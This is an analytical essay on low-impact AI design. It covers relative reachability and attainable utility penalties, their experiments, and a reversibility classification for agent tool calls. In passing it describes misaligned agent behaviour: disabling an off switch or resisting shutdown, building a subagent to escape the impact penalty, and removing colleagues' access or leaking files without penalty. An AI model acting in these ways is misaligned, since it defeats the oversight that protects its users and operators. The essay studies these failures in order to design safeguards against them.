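The 2019 results favored the stepwise baseline, but its main proponents soon changed their minds. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Inaction rollouts include the broken vase, so the agent is penalized for opening the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open.

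Closing the door is desirable offsetting, but the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to do it. The researchers therefore recommended the original inaction baseline, in which the door was never opened. To stop the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, they would rely on a better task reward, such as one given for every step in which the vase is intact.

Lindner and colleagues concluded that this did not solve the problem of offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects, and some tasks have no clear moment of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished also has a reason to avoid being shut down.

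Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. As Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, the agent would then get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The original inaction baseline instead uses a world where the agent never acted, which becomes less relevant the longer the agent works. In 2021 Krakovna still considered the choice of baseline an open question and said it might have no elegant answer.

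A gate that compares running a call with not running it uses the stepwise baseline, so it has the same problem with open doors. If an agent opens a network port for a task, the gate can account for the risk when it judges that call. But if the agent later forgets to close the port, there is no call for the gate to judge.

### The folder in numbers

In the folder example, one call deletes k of n files. Suppose all n files are present at first and nothing else changes the folder, so the baseline is the full folder. Reachability is undiscounted.

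Without a snapshot, the agent can reach all 2ⁿ patterns of present and absent files from the full folder, just by deleting. After the call, k files are gone for good and each of the other n − k may still be present or absent, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ patterns. The average loss of reachability is therefore:

- relative reachability = (2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

(The average leaves out states with the opposite snapshot status, because the agent can't create or remove a snapshot. Including them would halve every score.)

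With a permanent snapshot, the agent can restore any file, so it can still reach every pattern, including the full folder. Both measures are then 0.

| Files deleted (k) | Unreachability, no snapshot | Relative reachability, no snapshot | Either measure, permanent snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | More than 0.999 | 0 |

Unlike the label "delete", unreachability separates calls with a snapshot from those without one, and relative reachability also separates one lost file from two.

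However, the relative reachability score nearly stops growing after ten files. Each lost file halves the number of patterns that remain, so the first file adds half of the maximum score and the tenth adds less than 0.001. This brings back a milder form of the "what the hell effect". If β is 100 and sparing a file takes an extra step that reduces the agent's reward by 1, the agent will spare a sixth file, whose loss would add a penalty of about 1.6, but not a seventh, whose loss would add only about 0.8.

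A logarithm would prevent this. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power roughly as the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals the person can attain, so that power over unrelated things adds up. If each pattern of files counts as one goal, the full folder is worth n on this scale and the folder after the call is worth n − k. The loss is then k, which grows with every file lost.

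The penalty can also depend on how the agent divides up its calls. With the stepwise baseline, unreachability is 1 for every irreversible call, so deleting ten files in ten separate calls gives a total penalty of 10, while deleting them all in a single call gives 1. Under relative reachability, the penalties for the ten separate calls are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 0.999, the same as for the single call.

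Discounting would add a small penalty for the effort of restoring files. With γ = 0.99, deleting the only file in a folder scores 0.005 if it can be restored from a snapshot in one step, and 0.5 if there is no snapshot. But this doesn't help much with the eighth harmful call among the 1,000 deletes, where a program needed a file before anyone could restore it. Undiscounted relative reachability is 0 for that call. The discounted score is slightly higher, but it would be the same if no program needed the file.

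### What counts as a state

The folder calculation works because its states describe only the files and the snapshot. Real systems also have logs, and restoring a file adds an entry that the agent may not be able to remove. If the state included the log, no call that adds an entry would be reversible, and unreachability would be 1 even for a harmless read.

Krakovna advises describing states as coarsely as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. So relative reachability still uses coarse categories, but it applies them to states of the world, where a category can at least include the snapshot.

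Someone still has to decide which differences matter. The basic formula gives every state equal weight, so losing a company's only payroll ledger and losing a duplicate vacation photo both score 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. In the interview, Krakovna agreed that an impact measure entirely independent of human values probably can't be useful. For example, a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool does no harm unless the water was special in some way.

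The exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, since it requires the reachability of every state from every other. A folder of 30 files has about a billion possible states and therefore about a billion billion pairs of states. The formula above avoids checking each pair because the folder's rules are simple, but most environments have no such shortcut.

The 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues give some idea of how much worse an approximation performs than the exact method. They used a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, which creates the same incentives as relative reachability in environments without chance. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, the exact method avoided all side effects, while an approximation by a small neural network caused an average of 0.53 per episode. With three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. The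 approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no such reward.

Attainable utility uses a set of goals, so it does not need a list of every state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this measure with a method for adjusting the strength of the penalty while the agent is running.

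## Attainable utility: impact as a changed ability to pursue goals

Attainable utility preservation measures how well an agent could still do at a set of goals, whereas relative reachability measures which states it can still reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed the method in *Conservative Agency* for designers who expect to get the task reward wrong at first and to correct it after watching what the agent does. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, a corrected reward can send it to the right one. But if it breaks an expensive machine that the correct task also needs, correcting the reward comes too late.

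Nobody has written down the correct goal yet, so the agent can't protect it directly. Instead, it protects its ability to pursue other goals. The hope is that anything that damages the correct goal would also damage many of these others. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

### The formula

The other goals are called auxiliary rewards. The agent never pursues them, but it calculates how well it could, using a Q-value for each auxiliary reward Rᵢ. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent would collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. In this total, a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1 as before.

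- penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|
- scale(s) = the sum, over all i, of Qᵢ(s, no-op)
- total reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the task reward, and λ (lambda) weights the penalty, as β did for relative reachability. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards. After a no-op, the agent could collect 10 under the first and 30 under the second. After some action, it could collect 4 and 32. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8, and dividing it by the scale, 10 + 30 = 40, gives a scaled penalty of 0.2. If λ is 0.67, the action lowers the agent's reward by about 0.13.

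Without the scaling term, the size of the penalty would depend on arbitrary units. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty ten times as large, although the agent's situation would be the same. (Dividing by the sum of Q-values works only if the auxiliary rewards are positive. The designer can instead divide by the penalty of some mild action.)

Relative reachability is close to a special case of the attainable utility approach. If each auxiliary reward is given only for being in one particular state, the Q-values measure how easily the agent can reach each state.

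### Why gains count too

In the example, the penalty went up even though the second goal became easier. Turner and colleagues count gains because of the off-switch problem that came up with relative reachability. Avoiding shutdown leaves the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would miss it. The penalty on absolute change is also large if the agent shuts itself down when nobody intended to shut it down, so the agent has a reason to accept shutdown but not to seek it.

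The penalty also has the same drawback of discouraging useful changes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing something else.

### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. Four are close to environments described earlier. Options has the box (here a crate), Offset has the vase on the belt, Interference has the sushi (here a pallet) on its way to a person, and Correction has the off switch, which ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it. In the fifth, Damage, a person walks back and forth in the agent's way.

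An agent earned 1 for finishing the task, and in a score hidden from the agent, the researchers subtracted 2 for a side effect. By default, they used 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The main version planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its environment. The researchers also changed one design choice at a time to see which changes would cause failures.

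| Version | Environments it failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation, as designed | None |
| Penalizing only losses | Correction |
| Starting state as baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction as baseline | Offset |
| No model of the environment | Correction |
| Relative reachability (discounted, inaction baseline, losses only) | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

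The version of relative reachability that failed had a different baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains, so the table doesn't show that measuring impact by goals is better than measuring it by states.

More surprisingly, five random goals were enough to avoid side effects. Random numbers contain no information about crates or people, so one might expect to need an enormous set before some goal happened to resemble "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. That makes sense in a world with a few dozen states, where a crate stuck in a corner puts many of those states out of reach and so lowers the best result available under most goals.

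The version without a model, which learned its Q-values by trial and error, failed on the off switch because a Q-value measures how well the agent could do if it pursued the auxiliary goal from the very next step. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch one step later, so disabling it immediately hardly improves its prospects. For an auxiliary reward that gives 1 per step while the agent is on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. If disabling the switch were compared with actual shutdown, the penalty would be 250, given the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments. The planning version avoids this problem with the inaction rollouts described in the previous section, which continue the no-ops until the shutdown happens.

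The same gap would matter for a gate. Suppose an agent schedules a script that will empty a folder tonight. A one-step comparison gives this a score near zero, because the agent could cancel the script in its next step. In a rollout, the agent does nothing further, so the script runs and the lost files count in full.

### The folder, with one goal per file

Random goals are hard to interpret in a folder of files, so suppose instead that each of the n files has its own auxiliary reward, which equals 1 at each step while the file exists. All the files exist at first, and only the agent's actions change the folder.

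If the agent does nothing, each file goes on paying forever, so each Q-value is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If the agent deletes a file that has no snapshot, the file pays for the current step and never again, and its Q-value is 1. The difference is γ/(1 − γ). A call that deletes k files loses this amount k times, and the scale is n/(1 − γ), so:

- scaled penalty without a snapshot = γ × k / n

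With a permanent snapshot, the agent could restore any one file in the next step, so each goal loses only a single payment, worth γ. The scaled penalty is then γ × (1 − γ) × k / n. For a folder of 100 files and γ = 0.99:

| Files deleted (k) | Attainable utility, no snapshot | Attainable utility, permanent snapshot | Relative reachability, no snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
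| 2 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | More than 0.999 |

Relative reachability almost stops growing after ten files, but this penalty grows in proportion to the number deleted. Suppose again that sparing a file takes an extra step that lowers the agent's reward by 1. With λ = 150, each file in the call adds about 1.5 to the penalty, so the agent has as much reason to spare the seventh file as the first.

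The snapshot reduces the penalty by a factor of 100 without removing it, which seems about right for a deletion that someone would have to undo. But deleting all 100 files with a snapshot gets the same score as deleting one file without one, and whether those are equally bad depends on what that one file is.

Because the formula divides by the scale, it measures the share of the files lost, so deleting ten files scores 0.99 in a folder of ten and about 0.00001 on a disk of a million. Each file's share also grows as the agent deletes others. If the agent deletes the 100 files one call at a time, the first call scores 0.0099 and the last scores 0.99, because only one file is left by then. The scores add up to about 5.1, compared with 0.99 for deleting everything at once.

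The eighth harmful call from the earlier example, where a program needed a file before anyone could restore it, still gets a low score. Adding an auxiliary reward for finishing payroll on time would raise its score, but the designer would have to think of payroll in advance.

### A larger test

Tests in gridworlds with a few dozen states give little evidence about whether an impact measure would work anywhere else. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a harder set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. SafeLife's levels have billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could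 apply them to environments like these.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility with just one auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, then learned to reduce each picture of the surroundings to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward, then 3.9 million learning the actual task with the penalty applied.

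The researchers counted damage to green cells, which the task reward ignored. They compared where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. The table gives results relative to an agent with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells in marked areas | 28% | Higher |
| The same, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
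| The same as the first, with sources that keep producing yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

In two of the four tasks, the penalized agent surprisingly did better than the unpenalized one on both counts. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning, so the agent found good behavior sooner.

A much cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, did better on side effects in two of the tasks but earned less reward. It failed in the task with yellow cells, where the grid keeps changing whatever the agent does, and usually earned no reward. So attainable utility had its clearest advantage where the environment changes on its own, as real computer systems do.

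These results have several limits. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although even the method's worst settings beat the unpenalized agent. Adding more auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds but made the results worse here, and the researchers could not explain why. The penalty also shapes only the finished agent's behavior, so the agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns.

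Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still supports the method with evidence from toy gridworlds and the Game of Life. The section on layered checks discusses a 2026 adaptation to language-model agents.

### What someone has to supply

Every impact measure requires someone to supply a predictive model, a baseline, a weight, and a set of states or goals, in addition to the action itself.

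The **model** must predict what happens after the action and what would have happened without it. The planning agents in the gridworlds had a perfect model. A gate in front of a production database can't learn Q-values by deleting tables and observing the results, so it would need a simulation, a copy of the system or a language model's estimate. The model also needs an assumption about what the agent does next. Lindner and colleagues point out that if a rollout assumes the agent stops after its current action, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. Likewise, replacing a database table by dropping the old one and loading a new one looks purely destructive if the prediction stops after the drop.

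The choice of baseline, discussed in the previous section, is a little easier in software, because a no-op is usually harmless for an agent that edits files but not for one driving a car. Turner and colleagues note, however, that some environments have no such action.

The **weight**, λ, is easy to lower past its useful range, as Krakovna warned, and *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) adds that in some cases no safe range exists. In the gridworlds, the scaling term gives designers a reference point. Reaching the goal ends the episode and so reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero, which makes the scaled penalty exactly 1. The task reward is also 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. In SafeLife, the agent worked well with a final λ of 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving as λ rose further.

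### How coarse categories return

The choice of states or goals matters most when comparing impact measures with labels. A measure without such a choice would be useless, because every action changes something. As Armstrong and Levinstein observe, switching an AI on leaves particles in different places, and the differences grow with time. People want to limit important impact, and physics doesn't determine which differences are important.

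Their solution is to describe the world by a very large number of chosen variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values for all the variables count as the same world. The penalty is:

- R = the maximum, over all worlds w, of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

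V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w. X means the AI was switched on, and ¬X means it wasn't. R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values.

The variables must be so numerous and varied that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them, but they don't have to capture what people value. Armstrong and Levinstein think this would take millions or billions of variables. A person still has to choose them carefully, leaving out the AI's own electricity use, for example, because it differs whenever the AI is on. A measure designed to detect an AI taking over the world could also easily miss a lost payroll ledger.

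A whitelist makes the categories explicit. *Worrying about the Vase*, which Turner posted in 2018 under the username TurnTrout, proposes permitting a few kinds of change and penalizing all others. The agent estimates the class of each object. If its action turns a vase into shards, it receives a penalty unless "vase to shards" is on the whitelist. The agent learns the whitelist from examples of acceptable behavior. In 100 random gridworlds, at reasonable levels of sensor noise, an agent with a whitelist finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

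The post describes cases where this fails. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so the penalty is zero. An agent forbidden to break up a tile floor might come to see the floor as many separate tiles, and could then remove them one by one without breaking the rule. Likewise, if an agent overwrites every number in a spreadsheet with zero, the file is still a spreadsheet, so there is again no penalty.

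A commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* doubted that anyone could list all the important consequences of even a good goal, such as the longer lives that follow from curing cancer. The commenter pointed to a related method in which the agent asks a person about changes not on the list. A gate that allows known commands and asks about the rest has much the same design.

The choice of goals still matters for attainable utility, although random goals appear to avoid the problem because they require no list. The table shows the effect of this choice for the folder, assuming ten files, no snapshot and a γ very close to 1.

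| What the measure counts | 1 file deleted | 5 deleted | 9 deleted | All 10 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pattern of files, equally (relative reachability) | 0.5 | 0.969 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| One goal per file | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Many goals with a random value for each pattern | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| One goal: at least one file exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One goal: every file exists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

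The third row follows from the fact that the highest of N random numbers between 0 and 1 is N/(N + 1) on average. Ten files allow 1,024 patterns, and deleting one leaves 512. The best of 512 random values is almost as good as the best of 1,024, so losing the first file barely reduces the ability to pursue random goals.

The last two rows group all the files into one variable. In the final row, losing one file gets the same score as losing all ten, just as both get the same label from a gate that detects only "delete". Unlike the label, the grouped measure still reflects reversibility, because a snapshot would bring its score close to zero.

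Grouping can help when it reflects what people care about. Suppose that nine of the ten files are vacation photos and the tenth is the payroll ledger. Deleting the ledger scores 0.1 with one goal per file, but 0.5 with one goal for all the photos and one for payroll. But to group the files this way, the designer must know before the agent acts that the ledger is special.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may then choose a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more, but harmless, waste. Adjusting the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because "waste" is too coarse a category to separate toxic waste from harmless waste.

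SafeLife is the best evidence against this argument, because no person chose the auxiliary reward. But an autoencoder that reduces a whole picture to one number also produces a learned, coarse description, and the results depended on it. When Turner and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a random formula applied to the picture, the benefit disappeared in the task with red cells, although side effects still fell by 48% in the task with yellow cells.

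Attainable utility therefore depends on categories of states, as relative reachability does. Like a gate that reads labels, it cannot detect a difference that the categories omit. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) still called a formal definition of low impact elusive.

### Objections and replies

Attainable utility measures what the agent can do, but people care about what they can do themselves. Suppose an agent changes the permissions on a shared folder so that it can open the files and its colleagues can't. Every file still exists, so the agent can score as well as before on all the per-file goals, and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero if the agent emails a confidential file to a stranger.

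One reply is that designers act through the agent. If it can still do the correct task, they can correct its reward so that it does. This is convincing in SafeLife, where only the agent acts, but much less so in an office. Another reply is that an agent which takes options away from people usually gains power, which the penalty on gains would catch. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced the method, distinguishes actions that narrow what the agent can attain from "instrumentally convergent" ones, which are useful for almost any goal. The absolute value in the formula is meant to cover both. It would not cover the emailed file, because sending it neither reduces what the agent can attain nor makes the agent more powerful. Turner and colleagues themselves warn that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values. Heitzig and Potham's measure, described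 earlier, counts the goals that people can attain instead of using the agent's abilities as a substitute, but it then needs a model of those people.

A second objection is that a capable agent could build a subagent to do the task and then take the no-op forever. The penalty compares each action with the no-op, so from then on it is always zero, whatever the subagent does. Rollouts help if the model can predict the subagent's behavior, because the first agent is then penalized when it builds the subagent. They don't help if the subagent keeps the first agent's measured abilities at the level they would otherwise have had.

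One proposed repair uses the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward. This would penalize the agent for becoming much better at its own task, which is the main reason it would want a powerful helper. But the repair no longer protects against ordinary side effects, because breaking a vase doesn't change how well an agent can deliver boxes. It also doesn't fully close the loophole, since the no-op still carries no penalty once the helper exists. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables are less vulnerable to the loophole, because they describe the world and would reflect what the helper did to it.

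In the comments on the whitelist post, another reader questioned whether impact measures have a long-term role. The reader argued that some tasks, such as making money or winning a war, can't be done without many side effects, so an AI needs to know which effects its user would accept. An AI that knew this could also do simpler tasks safely without an impact measure. The reply was that people may not be sure the AI has learned the user's values correctly, and that an impact measure, like an off switch, is a second line of defense. That also seems right for a gate, which exists because the agent's own judgment might be wrong.

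Armstrong and Levinstein also point out that many AIs, each with a low impact, could have a large impact together, and that no measure of a single agent would detect this. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch. They warn that people stop patching a design when they run out of objections, which may be well before it is safe.

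## Reversibility: when the label and the recovery differ

Of the three dimensions of impact, reversibility is the easiest to test directly. An experimenter can carry out an action, try to undo it, and check what came back. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi did this with files, Git repositories, a database and three web browsers. They first defined what counts as undoing an action. By their definition, exact restoration has three conditions:

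- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log may list every value that an agent overwrote but provide no way to restore those values. A backup can't undo a customer's having read an email meant for someone else.

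Undoing a change can require a record of what was there before. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain et al., 2026), a study of agents that modify their own software, gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout setting from 30 seconds to 60. Afterward the system contains only the 60, so nobody can work out the old value from it. The record must also show whether the setting existed before the change, because if it didn't, undoing the change means deleting the setting.

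### Restoration and compensation

Someone may be able to compensate for a change even when nobody can restore the earlier state. A refund returns a customer's money but leaves two transactions on the statement. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, defines an action as compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leads to an acceptable state. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification.

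Waghmare and Sufi require that the person or agent responsible accept any difference that remains after recovery, and that the cost be known and limited. A refund button alone doesn't meet that standard, because a refund that arrives a week later does little for a customer whose rent payment bounced in the meantime.

These distinctions lead to five classes:

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
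|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the recorded state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an accepted equivalent | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
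| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing works | Never act without a person |

R3 also covers any change to access rights, credentials, availability or physical objects. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unrecognized call counts as R4. The classes don't measure severity. For example, an agent could take a shop's website offline for an hour with a change that someone can fully undo.

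The boundary around disclosure is less clear. Deliberately sending content to an outsider is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. But if a change merely triggers a notification, Waghmare and Sufi classify the change by whether someone can reverse it. Someone who thinks the notification matters would put the same tool in a higher class.

### How well the protocol's hints match

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They then translated the protocol's hints into the same classes. Read-only tools became R0. Tools that write became R4 if they could reach outside systems, and the rest became R3 if their hints marked them as destructive and R1 if not.

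There were 481 tools with hints that could be compared with the registry. The hints matched the registry for 363 tools and differed for 118. Of those 118, the hints gave a higher class than the registry for 85 and a lower class for 33.

| Class in the registry | Tools compared | Hints match | Hints higher | Hints lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 303 | 280 | 23 | 0 |
| R1 | 28 | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| R2 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
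| R3 | 39 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| R4 | 98 | 73 | 0 | 25 |

Most of the agreement comes from tools that only read. In the three middle classes, which concern how someone could recover, the hints matched for 10 of 80 tools. No combination of hints leads to R2, because none of the four records whether a compensating action exists.

In 81 of the 85 cases with a higher rating, the translation assigned R4 because the tool could write and might reach an outside system. Under that rule, editing a draft on a company's remote server gets the same irreversibility rating as emailing a stranger. A less strict rule would remove many of these mismatches, but it would also lower the rating of tools that do send things to strangers, because the hints don't distinguish them from tools that edit remote drafts.

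If a gate asks for approval at R2 and above, the default in Waghmare and Sufi's software, the hints and the registry lead to different decisions for 61 tools. A gate that used the hints would ask for approval for 41 tools that don't need it under the registry, and would let through 20 that do. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint and an R4 label.

The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance, so none of these figures is an error rate. Sufi reviewed 150 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. He left two undecided, and of his other 148 ratings, only 75 matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. He agreed with one of the 31 R1 labels and moved 15 of those tools to R2. Some disagreements were about whether outsiders would see a change and who would have to carry out the recovery. Others came from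 mistakes in the AI's proposed ratings, such as overlooking that a browser search tool could also write its results to a file.

The sample somewhat overstates the disagreement because it includes every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. If each class's match rate in the sample held across the whole registry, the AI-assisted review would have matched about 74% of the labels, close to the 75% that the hints matched. The comparison is rough, but with rates this close, it is hard to say whether the registry, the hints or the reviewer is wrong about a given tool.

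People and language models also disagree about the simpler question of whether an action is destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two people check the models' answers. In all five disagreements, the models called the action destructive and the people judged it reversible or harmless.

### When a colleague has edited the file

Experiments can settle some of these questions. Waghmare and Sufi chose their cases to test particular claims about recovery, so their results show ways an undo can fail but not how often it does.

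In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file after the researchers had saved a copy. In some runs, a second person then edited the same file. The researchers tried three ways to undo the agent's edit:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
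| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work is lost | File stays as it is | Agent's edit goes, colleague's stays |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work is lost | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify who changed what. When it can't separate the changes, a person decides. The results were the same for all four test files, which differed in characters and line endings.

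Restoring the whole file always succeeded if success means that every byte matches its state before the agent acted. That test doesn't account for what happened between the agent's action and the restoration.

A system can detect this kind of conflict by giving each file a version number that goes up with every change. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command shell driven by a language model, describes a conflict that is harder to detect. Suppose an agent installs a software package, and the user later installs another package that depends on it. Removing only the first leaves the package manager in an inconsistent state. To notice the problem, the system would have to trace which files each program reads.

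Undo features in current products have more conditions than their names suggest. Claude Code can rewind a project to an earlier point in a session. According to Anthropic, this covers changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools but not those it makes with shell commands. So the user can rewind the emptying of a file only if the agent did it with the file-editing tools. Rewinding also skips linked files and usually doesn't undo edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts). By default, Claude Code deletes the saved copies about 30 days after the session last saved one.

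### Commits and tables

Git, a version-control system, stores work as a series of commits, which are snapshots of a project's files. The registry classifies making a commit as R1 because a soft reset moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files alone. In ordinary cases, the reset left the branch, the files and the staging area (the changes chosen for the next commit) as they were before the commit.

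But the same undo failed when the commit completed a merge of two branches. While a merge is pending, Git keeps small markers that describe it. The soft reset didn't bring these back, although everything else the researchers measured had returned. According to Git's documentation, one marker points to the other branch, and a merge commit must have both branches as parents. If the user commits again without the markers, the new commit has the right files but no link to the other branch. When someone next merges the branches, Git may raise conflicts that people have already settled.

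The undo also failed when a contributor had added a commit after the agent's. A soft reset by one commit removes the latest commit, so it took the contributor's commit off the branch and left the agent's mistake in place. The contributor's file was still on disk. A simple guard prevented the reset from removing the wrong commit by blocking the undo when the agent's commit was no longer the latest.

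The database experiments used SQLite, a small database system. An agent created a table, and the researchers undid this by dropping the table. This restored the database's original structure and contents when the table was plain, but left an empty internal table behind when the table used SQLite's AUTOINCREMENT option. According to SQLite's documentation, the system creates this internal table automatically to record the highest row number, so that it never reuses one. The leftover table is a bounded difference that most users would accept, which fits the registry's R2 label.

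In another run, someone added a row to the new table before the researchers dropped the table. Dropping it deleted the row but returned the database exactly to its original state, so a program that checked the recovery by comparing the database before and after would not have detected the lost row.

A label can also overstate how hard an action is to reverse. The registry labels the row-update tool R4. The tool commits each update before it returns, so a later rollback command has nothing to roll back. However, the researchers could still reverse an update if they had saved the old values. Their reverse command restored those values only if nobody had changed the row since the update, so it did not overwrite newer changes.

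### Closing a browser tab

In the last experiment, the researchers typed a draft into a web page and closed the tab. They then tried to recover the draft, either by reopening the tab with the browser's command or by opening the page's address again.

| Where the draft was | Reopen the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the tab in Safari | Open the address again in any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
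| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Nothing | Nothing |
| Text box on a page that saves every change in the browser | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box on a page that saved only the first edit | Full draft | First edit only | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The registry puts closing a tab in R3, and the reviewer put closing the browser in R4. Both ratings are too high for a page that saves every change, as long as the user returns with the same browser profile. When the researchers restarted Chromium or Firefox with a separate profile, even the drafts that such pages had saved were missing.

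The difference between Safari and the other two browsers may come from the test setup, since Safari ran through its normal desktop interface and the others ran without a visible window. For a gate, the cause matters less than the fact that the reversibility of "close tab" varies.

### Action, state, actor and moment

In each of these experiments, the same action was recoverable in one situation and not in another. Reversibility is therefore a function of at least four things:

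- reversibility = r(action, state, actor, moment)

A pending merge is part of the state. So is a saved copy of the row that the agent is about to change.

Recovery depends on the authority and means of whoever attempts it. If an agent removes its own access to a shared folder, the owner can restore it in a minute, but the agent can't. To measure how much the means matter, Sah and colleagues collected 197 cases in which an agent had improved its own software with a change that it couldn't properly undo. With a basic set of recovery commands, a program that had full information could undo 48 of them. With additional commands for files, network connections and ordered lists, it could undo 191, so they call recoverability "relational".

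Whether an action can be undone depends on when someone tries, because other people keep working and saved copies expire. An agent may be able to cleanly undo an edit at noon but not at one o'clock, after a colleague has built on it. The definition used in classical planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, doesn't account for this. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the initial state. By that definition, dropping the table would count as reversible despite the lost row.

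A developer who labels a tool in advance knows the action but can only guess at the other three. Labeling for the worst case would mark an ordinary Git commit as hard to recover, even though it is among the safest things a coding agent does. A label based on the usual case would not account for the pending merge.

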